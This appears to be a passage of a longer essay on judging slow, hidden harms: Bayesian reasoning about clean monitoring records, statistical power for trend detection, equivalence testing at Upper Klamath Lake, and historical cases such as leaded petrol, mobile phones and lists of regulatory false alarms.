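Suppose a government confines a new product to a small group of users for twenty years. Each year that nobody detects a harm, more people will say that the product has proved safe and that the government should lift the limit. Whether they are right depends on how likely it was that someone would have detected a real harm by then.

### How far a clean record lowers the probability of harm

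Suppose 20% of products of a certain kind do serious slow harm. Suppose also that monitoring never raises a false alarm and has had a 10% chance of revealing each harm by now. Of 1,000 such products, 200 are harmful, and monitoring has exposed 20 of them. The other 180 still have clean records, and so do the 800 harmless products. A product with a clean record therefore has a 180 in 980 chance of being harmful, or about 18%.

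If the monitoring has a 90% chance of revealing each harm, only 20 harmful products still have clean records. The chance that a product with a clean record is harmful is then 20 in 820, or about 2.4%.

| Chance that monitoring would have revealed the harm by now | Probability of harm after a clean record |
|---|---|
| **0%** | 20% |
| **10%** | 18% |
| **50%** | 11% |
| **90%** | 2.4% |

A town with a 10% threshold for acting, like the one considering a water filter, should act when the probability of harm is 18% but not when it is 2.4%. Yet in both cases its residents could truthfully say that nobody had found any harm.

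If false alarms are possible, the calculation changes slightly. Let *d* be the chance that monitoring raises an alarm when the harm is real, and *f* the chance that it raises one when there is no harm. By Bayes' theorem, a clean record multiplies the odds of harm by

(1 − *d*) / (1 − *f*).

With *d* at 90% and *f* at 5%, the probability of harm falls from 20% to 2.6%, almost as far as before. If *d* and *f* are equal, the odds do not change, because the monitoring is as likely to raise an alarm about a safe product as about a dangerous one.

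The second Boston hospital in the DES investigation illustrates how weak the evidence from finding no cases can be. The hospital's 675 patients would have had about 337 daughters. If the drug caused the cancer in 1 in 1,000 exposed daughters, there was a 71% chance that none of the 337 would develop it. Herbst and his colleagues did find one case there. If they had found none, someone who had thought there was a 20% chance that the drug was that dangerous should have lowered their estimate only to 15%.

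A longer clean record is not always stronger evidence of safety either. Suppose the probability of harm starts at 20%, and each year's monitoring has an independent 10% chance of revealing the harm if it exists. After ten years without an alarm, the probability falls to 8%. But if the harm takes fifteen years to produce symptoms, the same ten years leave the probability at 20%. People who count the years of safe use are assuming that the harm could have appeared in any of those years.

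### How long a decline stays hidden

The chance that monitoring reveals a decline of a given size is its statistical power, which people can estimate before they see the results. Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, worked out how many years of monthly measurements scientists need to detect a steady change in quantities such as ozone or ultraviolet radiation:

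*n*\* = [ (3.3 *σ* / |*ω*|) × √((1 + *φ*) / (1 − *φ*)) ]^(2/3)

- *n*\* is the number of years of data that gives a 90% chance of detecting the trend.
- *ω* is the true trend, in per cent a year. The bars mean that its direction does not matter.
- *σ* is the noise, the standard deviation of the monthly figures around the trend once seasonal patterns are removed, in per cent.
- *φ* is the autocorrelation, the correlation between the noise in one month and the noise in the next.

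The number 3.3 comes from the standard of proof. Weatherhead and colleagues use the usual threshold of two standard errors, and a true trend has to be about 1.3 standard errors steeper than that to pass the test 90% of the time. With *n* years of data, the standard error is roughly *σ* / *n*^(3/2), multiplied by the square root in the formula. Setting the trend equal to 3.3 standard errors and solving for *n* gives the formula.

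Autocorrelation makes noise look like a trend. If each month tends to resemble the one before, the figures drift up or down for a while even when nothing lasting has changed. Each new month also adds less information, because the previous month partly predicts it.

Suppose a quantity falls by 5% a decade, with monthly noise of 10% and an autocorrelation of 0.5. Weatherhead and colleagues calculated that scientists need 23.4 years of data to detect this decline. By then the quantity has fallen by about 12%. Someone who ignored the autocorrelation would expect to need only 16.3 years and, if they had found no decline by then, might take that as good evidence that nothing was wrong. The same mistake also makes false alarms more likely, because it makes random drift look statistically significant.

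The wait varies greatly with the noise and the rate of decline. These figures all assume an autocorrelation of 0.5:

| Decline per decade | Monthly noise | Years of data needed | Amount lost by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5%** | 2% | 7.9 | 4% |
| **5%** | 10% | 23.4 | 12% |
| **5%** | 20% | 37.2 | 19% |
| **1%** | 2% | 23.4 | 2% |
| **1%** | 10% | 68.7 | 7% |
| **1%** | 20% | 109.2 | 11% |

When measurements are equally noisy, slower declines do less damage before anyone can detect them. A decline of 1% a decade stays hidden almost three times as long as one of 5%, but it does less damage in that time. This gives some support to waiting for evidence, provided that measurement starts when the decline does and that the damage stops once people discover it. Neither condition held for DES. Nobody was following the daughters, and when doctors stopped prescribing the drug in 1971, many daughters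 who would later become ill had already been born.

The same reasoning applies to the earlier example of yearly school reading tests. Twelve tests gave about a 50% chance of detecting a fall of half a point a year. A 90% chance takes seventeen tests, and by the seventeenth the average score has dropped by eight points.

The time needed to detect a trend varies widely between monitoring stations. Weatherhead and colleagues estimated that a change of 5% a decade in ultraviolet radiation would take between 15 and 24 years to detect at 14 American stations. For ozone near the ground, the estimates ranged from 12 years at Cape Grim in Tasmania to 56 years in Samoa. Twenty years without a detected trend would therefore be considerable evidence against one at Cape Grim, but very little evidence against one in Samoa.

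Trends in animal populations can take just as long to detect. In *Minimum Time Required to Detect Population Trends*, White (2019) examined 822 vertebrate populations and found that 72% needed at least ten years of continuous monitoring for high statistical power.

*Population ecology and the management of whale watching operations* gives an example from a little-studied group of dolphins. The surveys could reliably detect a change of 13% a year, which would have meant losing about a third of the animals during the study. The best estimate of the change was 1.8% a year, with a standard error of four percentage points, so the population could have been growing, shrinking or stable. If it were shrinking by 1.8% a year, about a fifth of the dolphins would be gone by the time annual surveys had an 80% chance of detecting the decline, after 12 years. Reaching a 95% chance would take 15 years.

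In some fisheries, officials did wait for convincing evidence. *The Development of Scientific Advice with Incomplete Information*, by the fisheries scientists Hilborn and Peterman, describes several herring stocks in the North Atlantic and the North Sea in the early 1970s. Scientists did not recommend strong limits on fishing until they were sure that fewer young fish were joining the stocks. The number of young fish varies so much from year to year that scientists had proof only after the breeding population had fallen drastically and several stocks were severely depleted.

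### When more data would not help

All these waiting times assume that people know how the noise behaves. Weatherhead and colleagues' formula uses what *The significance of trends in long-term correlated records* (2014) describes as the most basic model of short-term correlation. Each month's noise depends directly only on the month before, so correlations fade quickly. With an autocorrelation *φ* of 0.5, the correlation between months half a year apart is below 2%. Under this model, *n* correlated months are worth about *n*(1 − *φ*) / (1 + *φ*) independent ones, so the 281 months in 23.4 years are worth about 94. If natural swings last for decades, a long record is worth much less than the formula implies, and a record with no detected decline is weaker evidence than it seems.

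People also have to estimate the autocorrelation, usually from a short record. For ozone above Tateno in Japan, the formula gives a wait of 13.6 years to detect a change of 3% a decade. If scientists had estimated the autocorrelation from two years of data, the true wait could plausibly have been from 9 to 20 years. An estimate that monitoring had a 90% chance of revealing a harm is therefore likely to be rough.

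A change of instrument can hide a decline even in a long record. Suppose a quantity falls by 5% a decade for twenty years, and halfway through, the monitoring station installs a new instrument that reads 5% too high. If nobody corrects for the change, the estimated decline will be only 1.25% a decade. An instrument that read 5% too low could make a stable quantity appear to decline.

Analysts who know when the instrument changed can allow for it, but they must also estimate the size of the jump as well as the trend. This makes the wait to detect a trend about 50% longer in the worst case, when the change comes halfway through the record. Running both instruments side by side for a while removes much of the extra uncertainty. Schools that replace one reading test with another face the same problem and could deal with it by giving some pupils both tests.

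A more serious failure occurs when a measurement stops tracking what people care about. Fishery scientists often use a day's catch to estimate how many fish are left. Hilborn and Peterman warn that better technology often biases this measure strongly. Suppose better equipment makes each boat 3% more effective every year, while the stock shrinks just fast enough to cancel the gain. Each boat's daily catch stays level, but after twenty years the stock has lost about 45% of its fish.

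No amount of extra data on daily catches would reveal that decline. A power calculation would mislead, because the low noise would make the monitoring look sensitive. The chance of detection is zero, so by Bayes' theorem the clean record should not change anyone's estimate of the probability of harm. To detect the decline, scientists need a different measurement, such as a survey that uses the same nets in the same places every year.

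### A case where a clean record is informative

People can sometimes learn something from a lack of change. Since 2005, the Glenelg Ark programme in southeastern Australia has put out poisoned bait for foxes to help two small marsupials, the southern brown bandicoot and the long-nosed potoroo. Both became more common in the baited areas in the early years, but later monitoring found little sign of further improvement. The managers did not know whether the recovery had stalled or their monitoring was too weak to detect it.

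Menon, Southwell and colleagues (2026), in *Spatially explicit power analysis reveals challenges*, tested the monitoring by simulation. They used 2,132 recording periods from automatic cameras to estimate where each species lived and how often a camera would photograph it. They then simulated increases and decreases over ten years, generated the records that 240 monitoring sites would produce, and counted how often the analysis detected the change. The statistical power was above 80% for the changes the programme had set out to detect. They concluded that the absence of a clear increase over the previous eight years probably meant the animals' numbers had levelled off under the current management.

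If the managers had given a further increase a 50% chance, failing to detect one through monitoring with 80% power and a 5% chance of a false alarm should have lowered that probability to about 17%. They would then have good reason to stop looking for a better monitoring system and ask what else was holding the animals back. Feral cats are one possible cause, since they may benefit when people kill foxes.

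But the reassurance applies only to fairly large changes. Menon and colleagues found that the power to detect a change depended heavily on its size, and they measured an increase as a share of the sites the species did not yet occupy. For a marsupial living at 20% of the sites, a "10% increase" means a rise to 28%, which is two-fifths more sites than before. A smaller increase could have gone undetected.

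### Acting on a result that is not significant

Officials who change nothing because a study found no significant decline are still choosing between two risks, acting on a false alarm and missing a real decline. Hilborn and Peterman try to calculate how such officials weigh the two. In their example, a test of whether a fish stock is shrinking has a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 40% chance of missing a real decline. The test finds no significant decline, and the managers let fishing continue. Dividing 40% by 5%, Hilborn and Peterman conclude that the managers are acting as if a false alarm were more than eight times as bad as a missed decline.

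That figure is too high because it ignores how likely the decline was in the first place. If the managers had thought a decline as likely as not before the test, its probability after the test is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.95), or about 30%. Letting fishing continue then has the lower expected cost, unless a missed decline would cost more than 2.4 times as much as a false alarm. A weaker version of Hilborn and Peterman's practical point still holds. They argue that missed declines often cost more in fisheries, and if the ratio is above 2.4, the managers should restrict fishing even though the test found no decline.

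The legal scholar Adelman points out in *Harmonizing Methods of Scientific Inference With the Precautionary Principle* that researchers can use an equivalence test instead of presuming an environmental impact "benign until proven guilty", as they almost always do in standard tests. In an equivalence test, they start by assuming the effect of concern exists and check whether the data rule it out.

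### Upper Klamath Lake

A dispute over Upper Klamath Lake, in southern Oregon, allows a direct comparison of the two kinds of test. The lake is the main home of two endangered fish, the Lost River sucker and the shortnose sucker. In most summers, algae grow thickly there and then decay, which uses up the oxygen in the water. Low oxygen contributed to mass deaths in 1995, 1996 and 1997 that may have killed up to half the adult suckers.

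In 2001 the US Fish and Wildlife Service recommended keeping the lake above certain levels, reasoning that deeper water might dilute the algae or keep the wind from stirring up phosphorus that feeds them. The agency had few measurements from the lake itself and relied mainly on general ecology and studies of similar lakes. The government then asked the National Research Council, which advises it on science, to review the recommendation. The council's committee compared water levels with peak algae in the nine years with data and concluded that there was "no scientific support" for the idea that higher levels meant better water.

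McGarvey (2007), in *Merging Precaution with Sound Science under the Endangered Species Act*, reanalysed the nine years. In the best-fitting line, each extra metre of water went with 31.5 fewer micrograms of chlorophyll (a standard measure of algae) per litre, a drop of about 14% from the average of 230.5. But water level accounted for only 8% of the variation in algae (*r*² = 0.08), so the slope could easily have arisen by chance.

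McGarvey then reversed the test. He assumed that raising the lake by a metre would reduce algae by at least 10%, and asked how often nine years of data would show a link as weak as the observed one, or weaker, if the true reduction were exactly 10%. He repeated this for reductions of 30% and 50%. A result below 0.05 would rule out the assumed effect by the usual standard. The slope and *r*² also imply roughly how likely an ordinary test was to detect each effect:

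| Assumed reduction in algae | Chance that an ordinary test would detect it | Result of the reversed test (*P*) | Ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | About 13% | 0.58 | No |
| **30%** | About 46% | 0.20 | No |
| **50%** | About 82% | 0.04 | Yes |

An ordinary test on these data was very unlikely to detect a 10% reduction, so its failure to find one was almost no evidence against a reduction of that size. The test would probably have detected a 50% reduction, and the reversed test rules that effect out. The committee could fairly have said that a metre of water was unlikely to halve the algae, but it had no basis for treating smaller benefits as disproved.

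These results do not prove the agency's case either. The value of 0.58 means only that the data are quite compatible with a 10% reduction, not that there is a 58% probability that higher water helps. The data are also compatible with no effect, and even with harm. At the 5% level, neither kind of test can exclude effects between a reduction of about 47% and an increase of about 20%.

Both sides' arguments therefore depended on who bore the burden of proof. The committee declined to apply the precautionary principle because it considered that a policy decision outside its task. But a conventional test also assigns the burden, in this case to the agency. McGarvey argues that Congress had already settled who bore it when it told the agency in 1979 to "give the benefit of the doubt to the species". On that reading, opponents of higher lake levels had to rule out a worthwhile benefit, and nine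 years of data were not enough to do so.

An equivalence test also requires people to say how large an effect would matter, whereas an ordinary test lets them argue about whether there is "an effect" without doing so. If the agency needed a 50% reduction to justify holding back so much water, it should have dropped the plan. If a 10% reduction would have saved enough fish, the plan remained worth considering.

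This is also the test's weak point, because whoever chooses the size can often determine the result. A company that must rule out a harm will want the law to count only large harms as serious, while its critics will want even tiny ones to count. The parties therefore need to agree on the size before they see the data, preferably by asking what loss would justify the proposed restriction.

Reversing the test also changes who benefits from noisy data, which favour whoever denies the harm in an ordinary test. In an equivalence test, noisy data leave the presumption of harm in place, so a company has to collect better data to overturn it. Even a harmless product will fail if good data are impossible to collect.

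With enough data, the choice of statistical test matters much less. Seventeen yearly reading tests give a 90% chance of detecting a fall of half a point a year. If reading is not changing at all, the same data give about a 90% chance that an equivalence test will rule out such a fall.

### What each side should have to supply

Anyone who cites a record with no detected decline as evidence of stability should say how large a decline the monitoring could have detected. Hilborn and Peterman recommend that scientists who find no significant effect report the smallest effect they would have had a good chance (such as 80%) of detecting. For Upper Klamath Lake, that would have been a reduction of about half. A committee that reported this figure would have struggled to present its result as evidence against smaller benefits.

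Anyone who claims stability should also explain why the measurements would change if the harm existed. Records of healthy newborns can't rule out cancers that appear at eighteen, and the daily catch can stay steady while fish stocks fall if boats are improving.

Someone assessing a possible harm should not demand evidence that could not exist yet even if the harm were real. In 1950, the oldest daughters of women who took DES during pregnancy were about ten years old. A doctor who refused to worry about cancer in young women until he saw a case would have been asking for evidence that nobody could provide, whether the drug was dangerous or safe.

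By Bayes' theorem, an observation is evidence about a claim only if its probability depends on whether the claim is true. If a camera could film the distant past, the lack of a film of human evolution would count heavily against evolution. No such camera exists, so nobody would have the film whether or not evolution happened, and its absence is not evidence either way.

People often do not know whether their monitoring could have detected a harm. Suppose it is equally likely that the monitoring has a 90% chance of detecting the harm and that it cannot detect it at all. The overall chance of detection is then 45%, and a clean record lowers the probability of harm from 20% to 12%. If someone later discovers that the monitoring could never have worked, the probability should return to 20%. People may therefore reasonably become more worried without any new sign of harm.

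But the probability does not rise above 20%. The current impossibility of proof is a reason not to dismiss a warning, but it is not evidence that the warning is right. Someone who claims that a new sweetener will make its users' grandchildren infertile can also say that proof is impossible for now. People who warn of a hidden decline therefore need evidence that could already exist. A general feeling that things are getting worse is not enough, because people readily perceive decline where there is none.

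People who claim there is a hidden harm should start by naming a mechanism, a specific way the suspected cause would do the damage. Others then have a reason to take the claim seriously before any harm appears, and they know where to look for it. Laplan's warning about DES partly did this by naming the organ systems at risk.

A mechanism usually implies an early sign that people could observe before the harm becomes plain. If DES disturbed the development of the reproductive organs, researchers could have looked for abnormalities in the young of treated animals within months. If pupils' reading is getting worse because they rarely read anything long, their scores on the longest passages should fall before their overall scores do. With an early sign, a question that would take twenty years to settle can take two or three. The sign can mislead if the mechanism is wrong, so finding it strengthens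 the claim without proving it.

People who make such a claim should also say in advance what would count against it, and by when. Someone who thinks reading is declining could agree to drop the claim if seventeen yearly tests rule out a fall of half a point a year. Without such a commitment, they can fit the claim to any result, by saying that the decline has begun if scores fall and that it is still hidden if scores hold steady. A claim that fits every possible result equally well gains no support from any of them.

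An illness that has not appeared after ten years may still take twenty, but the wait should make someone who predicted it less confident that it will come at all. Suppose she starts with a 20% probability that a product will cause the illness and thinks that, if it does, the illness is equally likely to appear after ten, twenty or thirty years. If doctors would be certain to notice it once it appeared, her probability should fall to 14% after ten years without a case, to 8% after twenty, and to zero after thirty.

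## How often warnings of slow harm turned out to be right

A starting probability of 20% is only an assumption. The natural way to replace it is to count how many earlier warnings of slow harm were right. Some were right about enormous harms. In the 1920s, for example, several American scientists correctly warned that lead in petrol would slowly poison the public.

### The warnings about leaded petrol

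In 1921, chemists at General Motors found that adding tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engines from knocking, which happens when the fuel ignites too early. Physicians had known since antiquity that lead damages the mind. In October 1922, the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust from exhausts would probably stay near the ground on busy streets.

According to Rosner and Markowitz's *A 'Gift of God'?*, one official responded to warnings about leaded petrol by proposing experiments. The director of the division that would have run them objected that they might take a year, and that ordinary use would show whether there was a risk. The Surgeon General asked the industry instead. Thomas Midgley of General Motors replied that the company had no experimental data but expected the average street to be almost free of lead. Leaded petrol went on sale in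 February 1923.

General Motors then paid the US Bureau of Mines to test the exhaust on animals. By 1924 the contract gave the Ethyl Corporation, which made and sold the additive, the right to approve anything the Bureau published. Of the 49 workers who processed the compound at a Standard Oil laboratory in New Jersey, five died and 35 became severely ill that October. The day after the fifth death, the Bureau announced that it had found no danger to the public. Critics objected that it had tested too few animals for too short a time.

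New York City and several states banned leaded petrol. In May 1925 the makers suspended sales, and the Surgeon General called a conference. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted there that conditions would "grow worse so gradually" that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public noticed (Needleman and Gee, *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*). *Lead in Air, Soil, and Blood* quotes his view that 999 out of 1,000 ordinary doctors would fail to recognise poisoning from inhaled lead.

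### Kehoe's rule

Robert Kehoe, a physician who advised the Ethyl Corporation, answered the critics by promising that the company would stop selling leaded petrol "from that moment" if anyone showed "an actual danger to the public". Until then, he argued, nobody should discard such a useful product on the basis of opinion. Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, notes that another doctor at the conference instead proposed keeping the fuel off the market until someone conclusively showed that it was not poisonous.

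The critics had little evidence about the general public, and most of the data at the conference came from the industry. A committee of experts reported in January 1926 that there were "no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded petrol if regulations controlled its use. But it warned that wider use might eventually cause "chronic degenerative diseases of a less obvious character", and it urged the government to keep investigating. The Public Health Service took Kehoe's advice and left further research to the industry, and sales resumed that year.

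Kehoe's rule put the burden of proof on the critics, made continued sale the default and left the standard of proof undefined. It might still have worked if independent researchers had been looking for harm. But for about forty years nearly all the funding for lead research came from the industry, and most of it went to Kehoe's laboratory in Cincinnati. By the early 1970s, Americans were burning more than 270,000 tons of lead a year in petrol.

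### Patterson and the "normal" level of lead

Kehoe's main evidence of safety was that people who did not handle leaded petrol also had lead in their bodies. Needleman (1998) describes his tests in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*. Kehoe first tested workers at a factory in Dayton, Ohio, who did not work directly with the lead compound. When critics pointed out that the factory might have exposed them, he tested farmers in a village outside Mexico City. They also had lead in their blood, and Kehoe concluded that lead was a normal part of the human body. But the farmers ate from dishes that contained lead, so Kehoe still had no unexposed group. The DES investigators would have had the same problem if every mother had taken the drug.

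Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, discovered the mistake while trying to measure the age of the Earth. His samples contained far more lead than theory predicted, because lead was getting in from his chemicals and the laboratory air. He built a laboratory with filtered air and purified water, and measured lead in Greenland ice, deep-sea tuna and ancient mummies. In 1965 he reported that Americans typically carried about 100 times as much lead as people would naturally have. He estimated the natural level in air at 0.0005 micrograms per cubic metre, while city air contained more than 1 microgram, about 2,000 times as much.

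Kehoe reviewed Patterson's paper for the journal and recommended publishing it so that its faults would be on display. After it appeared, the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute did not renew their research contracts with Patterson.

Patterson had shown that Kehoe's evidence could not establish that typical levels of lead were harmless, because everyone Kehoe had tested was carrying lead from industry. He had not shown that those levels made anyone ill. Kehoe treated poisoning as something a person either had or did not have, and said it did not occur in young children with less than 80 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood. Patterson thought instead that the harm increased continuously with the dose. American health authorities now follow up children at 3.5 micrograms per decilitre, less than a twentieth of Kehoe's figure.

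At a Senate hearing in 1966, Kehoe testified that there was "not the slightest evidence" that motorists or traffic policemen were taking in more lead than in 1937. He relied partly on air samples from Cincinnati, which showed lead levels falling. Needleman points out that the early samples came from industrial sites more often than the later ones did, so the change in sampling alone may have produced the decline.

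### The phase-out

Direct evidence of subtle harm from lead came late, in 1979, when Needleman and colleagues compared schoolchildren who had a lot of lead in their baby teeth with children who had little. Neither group had symptoms of lead poisoning, but the high-lead group scored about four and a half points lower on IQ tests.

By then the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had already begun removing lead from petrol. It had commissioned a review from the National Research Council, but did not rely on the resulting 1972 report because several contributors had ties to the oil and lead industries, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*. To protect health, the agency required refiners to reduce lead, and manufacturers failed to overturn the rules in court.

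The phase-out of leaded petrol also had a reason unrelated to health. From 1975 most new American cars had catalytic converters to clean their exhaust, and lead ruins the catalyst, so their drivers needed unleaded petrol whether or not anyone had proved that lead was harming children. The average American child's blood lead fell from 15 micrograms per decilitre in 1978 to 3.6 by the 1990s. The European Union banned leaded petrol in 2000, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

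### How much intelligence Americans lost

McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated how much IQ Americans lost to childhood lead exposure. They used national surveys that measured lead in the blood of 11,616 young children between 1976 and 2016. For 1940 to 1975, when no such surveys existed, they predicted children's lead levels from the amount of leaded petrol Americans bought, using the relationship between the two from 1976 to 1993. They then sorted the children born in each year into seven bands of exposure, assigned each band an IQ loss taken from an earlier study of children in several countries, and added up the losses.

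Americans alive in 2015 had lost a total of 824 million IQ points to childhood lead exposure, or 2.6 points per person. More than 170 million of them had blood lead levels above 5 micrograms per decilitre in early childhood. The average loss varied widely by year of birth, and reached 5.9 points among people born between 1966 and 1970.

That highest figure comes entirely from years for which McFarland and colleagues had to predict blood lead. They assumed that petrol and blood lead were related in the same way before 1976 as afterwards. The fit was close in the later years, but the prediction does not account for differences in other sources, such as lead that had built up in city soil. A single blood test also does not measure how long a child was exposed. The total loss includes harm from lead in paint and pipes, so petrol did not cause all of it. The link between lead and IQ comes from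 observational studies, so other differences between children may explain part of that link.

Even half the estimated loss would be enormous, yet nobody could have seen it by watching the average, because American IQ scores were rising by about three points a decade through much of the twentieth century, for reasons that researchers still debate. Teachers and parents who noticed no decline were right, but lead still made people's scores lower than they would otherwise have been.

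*20th century lead exposure damaged American mental health* (Duke Today, 2024) describes a later study in which the same researchers concluded that childhood lead exposure had also harmed Americans' mental health, most of all among people born between 1965 and 1980.

### Mobile phones and brain cancer

Many people expected mobile phones to follow the same course. In 1993 a Florida man said on national television that his wife's phone had caused her fatal brain tumour, and some early studies supported the suspicion. Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* cites pooled data from the Nordic countries and Britain in which people who had used a mobile phone for at least ten years had a higher risk of glioma, a type of brain tumour, on the side of the head where they held the phone.

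In case-control studies of mobile phones and brain tumours, researchers asked patients to recall their phone use from years before. Someone with a tumour behind the left ear may wrongly remember holding the phone there. The largest such study, Interphone, appeared in 2010 and covered 2,708 glioma patients in 13 countries. Compared with people who had not used a mobile phone regularly, the odds of glioma were 40% higher among the tenth of users who had talked the most, but 19% lower among regular users as a whole. Phones presumably do not prevent cancer, so the lower odds suggest a flaw in the comparison that could also have produced the 40% increase. In 2011 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classified radiation from phones as "possibly carcinogenic".

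Later researchers avoided the problem of memory by asking people about their phone use first and then recording who became ill. Schüz and colleagues (2022) followed 776,156 British women for about 14 years and found no more brain tumours among phone users than among non-users. Feychting and colleagues (2024) followed 264,574 people in five European countries for a median of seven years and found that each extra 100 hours of calls made no measurable difference to the risk of glioma. Only 149 participants developed glioma, so the study could have missed a small effect.

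Karipidis and colleagues (2024) reviewed 63 papers for the World Health Organization on people's exposure to radio-frequency radiation. They found that mobile phone users had 1.01 times the glioma risk of other people, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.89 to 1.13. About six people in 100,000 develop a glioma each year, so even the top of that range would mean less than one extra case per 100,000 people a year.

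Animal experiments still provide some evidence for the warning. Mevissen and colleagues (2025) reviewed them for the same organisation and concluded with high certainty that this radiation increased gliomas and a rare heart tumour in male rats. In the best-known of these experiments, however, researchers irradiated the rats' whole bodies for nine hours a day over two years. A tumour that takes forty years to develop would also not yet have appeared in most phone users. But the original warning was about ten years of use, and large studies have tested that without confirming it.

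A similar suspicion about power lines has lasted longer. In 1979 Wertheimer and Leeper reported that children in Denver who had died of cancer had lived near high-current wiring more often than other children. A pooled analysis by Ahlbom and colleagues in 2000 found that leukaemia was twice as common among children in the strongest magnetic fields, though fewer than 1% of children lived in such homes. Amoon and colleagues pooled newer studies in 2022 and estimated the risk at 1.01 times the usual level, but the margin of error ran from 0.61 to 1.66, so they could not rule out a moderate effect.

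### An attempt to count the false alarms

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, investigated how often governments had acted on false alarms. They collected 88 cases that other writers had described as overreactions, many of them from a few books critical of regulation. They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if a government had regulated the suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk did not exist. For evidence, they looked first for reviews by international bodies, then for national ones, and then for journal articles.

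Hansen and Tickner's later chapter lists all 88 verdicts:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **The risk was real** | 28 | Acid rain |
| **The evidence is unsettled** | 32 | Mobile phones |
| **The alarm led to no regulation** | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| **Critics considered only one of several dangers** | 7 | Nuclear power |
| **Reducing one risk could increase another** | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
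| **Genuine false alarm** | 4 | Saccharin |

The four genuine false alarms were the artificial sweetener saccharin, food irradiation, a feared swine flu epidemic in 1976 and a crop disease that threatened American maize in 1971. Only the first two concerned slow harm. Saccharin caused bladder cancer in rats, and in 1977 the United States required a warning label. Scientists later concluded that the mechanism in rats does not operate in people. The flu and maize warnings were forecasts about the next season, so people soon found out whether they were right.

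Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between", but their figure of four counts mistaken regulations, not mistaken warnings. In 1998 a study of 12 children suggested that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine might cause autism. Large studies found no link, but many British parents had refused the vaccine in the meantime. This warning does not count as a false alarm in the table because health authorities never restricted the vaccine. Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, is in the same category. Its manufacturer withdrew it in 1983 after lawsuits over birth defects that later research did not connect to the drug. The category also includes the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that did injure many women, so it contains both correct and mistaken warnings.

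The standard of proof also makes a large difference. Hansen and Tickner count a warning as a false alarm only if researchers have shown with high confidence that there is no harm, which is hard to do. They mention that IARC had classified only one substance as probably *not* causing cancer in people. In effect, they put the burden of proof on whoever says a warning was wrong.

Cox (2007) objects in *Regulatory False Positives* that they were much less strict about calling a risk real. They sometimes treated a statistical association as proof of cause, or took a regulator's deliberately cautious assumptions as the true values. He argues that such criteria can classify even nonexistent risks as real. The objection is serious because a third of the cases depend on the judgment that a risk was real.

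### Why a list of disputes gives no error rate

If only the 28 real risks and the four genuine false alarms count, 88% of the warnings were right. If all 32 unsettled cases turn out to be false alarms, the figure falls to 44%. Neither number estimates how often warnings in general come true, because most warnings never become famous enough to get on such a list.

Suppose scientists and campaigners raise 1,000 warnings, of which 100 are right. Suppose also that 30% of the correct warnings but only 1% of the mistaken ones lead to a well-known dispute, because governments are more likely to act on correct warnings and companies are more likely to fight back. A list of these disputes would contain 30 correct warnings and nine mistaken ones, so 77% of the warnings on it would be right, compared with 10% of all warnings raised.

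The bias can also run the other way, because the writers who supplied the 88 cases chose them as examples of needless alarm and had no reason to include dangers that everyone accepts. So many of their examples were real or unsettled that there is good evidence these critics were too quick to dismiss warnings as false alarms, but this isn't evidence about the warnings they left out.

The European Environment Agency published two volumes of case studies called *Late lessons from early warnings*, in 2001 and 2013, which include the chapters on DES and leaded petrol. The editors of the first volume asked each author when the first credible scientific warning appeared and when anyone acted on it. The gap was decades in many cases and more than a century in some.

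Every case in the first volume of *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* was a missed harm. The editors had asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received none they considered suitable. The European Environment Agency later acknowledged this gap and included Hansen and Tickner's chapter in the second volume to fill it, though most cases in that volume are also missed harms.

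The *Late lessons* volumes give good evidence that when a slow harm was real, somebody had often warned of it early and been ignored. They do not show how often a warning means that there is harm, because researchers would also have to follow up the warnings that came to nothing. Similarly, someone who studied only house fires might find that a smoke alarm had nearly always sounded first, but would not learn how often alarms go off without a fire.

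### Why people miss some declines and imagine others

Without a reliable count, people tend to judge for themselves whether things are getting worse. They can miss a real decline or perceive one that isn't happening.

In *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries* (1995), the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly argued that each generation in his field takes the fish stocks at the start of its career as normal and measures later losses from there. The next generation starts with smaller stocks and takes those as normal. The total loss can be huge even though each generation sees only part of it.

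Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues (2005) found this pattern among 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California. Old fishers named five times as many depleted species as young ones did, and had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day ever. Few young fishers knew that this large fish had once been common. Old fishers might exaggerate, but McClenachan (2009) used evidence that does not depend on memory, estimating the size of fish from photographs of tourists posing with their catch in Key West, Florida. Tourists kept posing with their catch even as the average weight of the fish fell from about 20 kilograms in 1956 to 2.3 kilograms in 2007.

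Mastroianni and Gilbert documented the opposite failure in *The illusion of moral decline* (2023). They collected 177 questions from American surveys between 1949 and 2019 that asked whether morality was changing. On 84% of them, most people said it was getting worse. People in dozens of other countries said the same.

To check whether these people were right, Mastroianni and Gilbert gathered 107 other questions that pollsters had put to about 4.5 million Americans between 1965 and 2020. The questions were about behaviour at the time, such as whether others had treated the respondent with respect the day before. If morality had been falling for decades, the answers should have become steadily worse, but they hardly changed.

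Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that people pay more attention to bad behaviour than to good, and that bad memories lose their emotional force faster than good ones. Together, these tendencies would always make the present look worse than the past. If this is right, people should see less moral decline among those they know personally, and little in the years before they were born, because they have no memories of that time. Further surveys supported both predictions.

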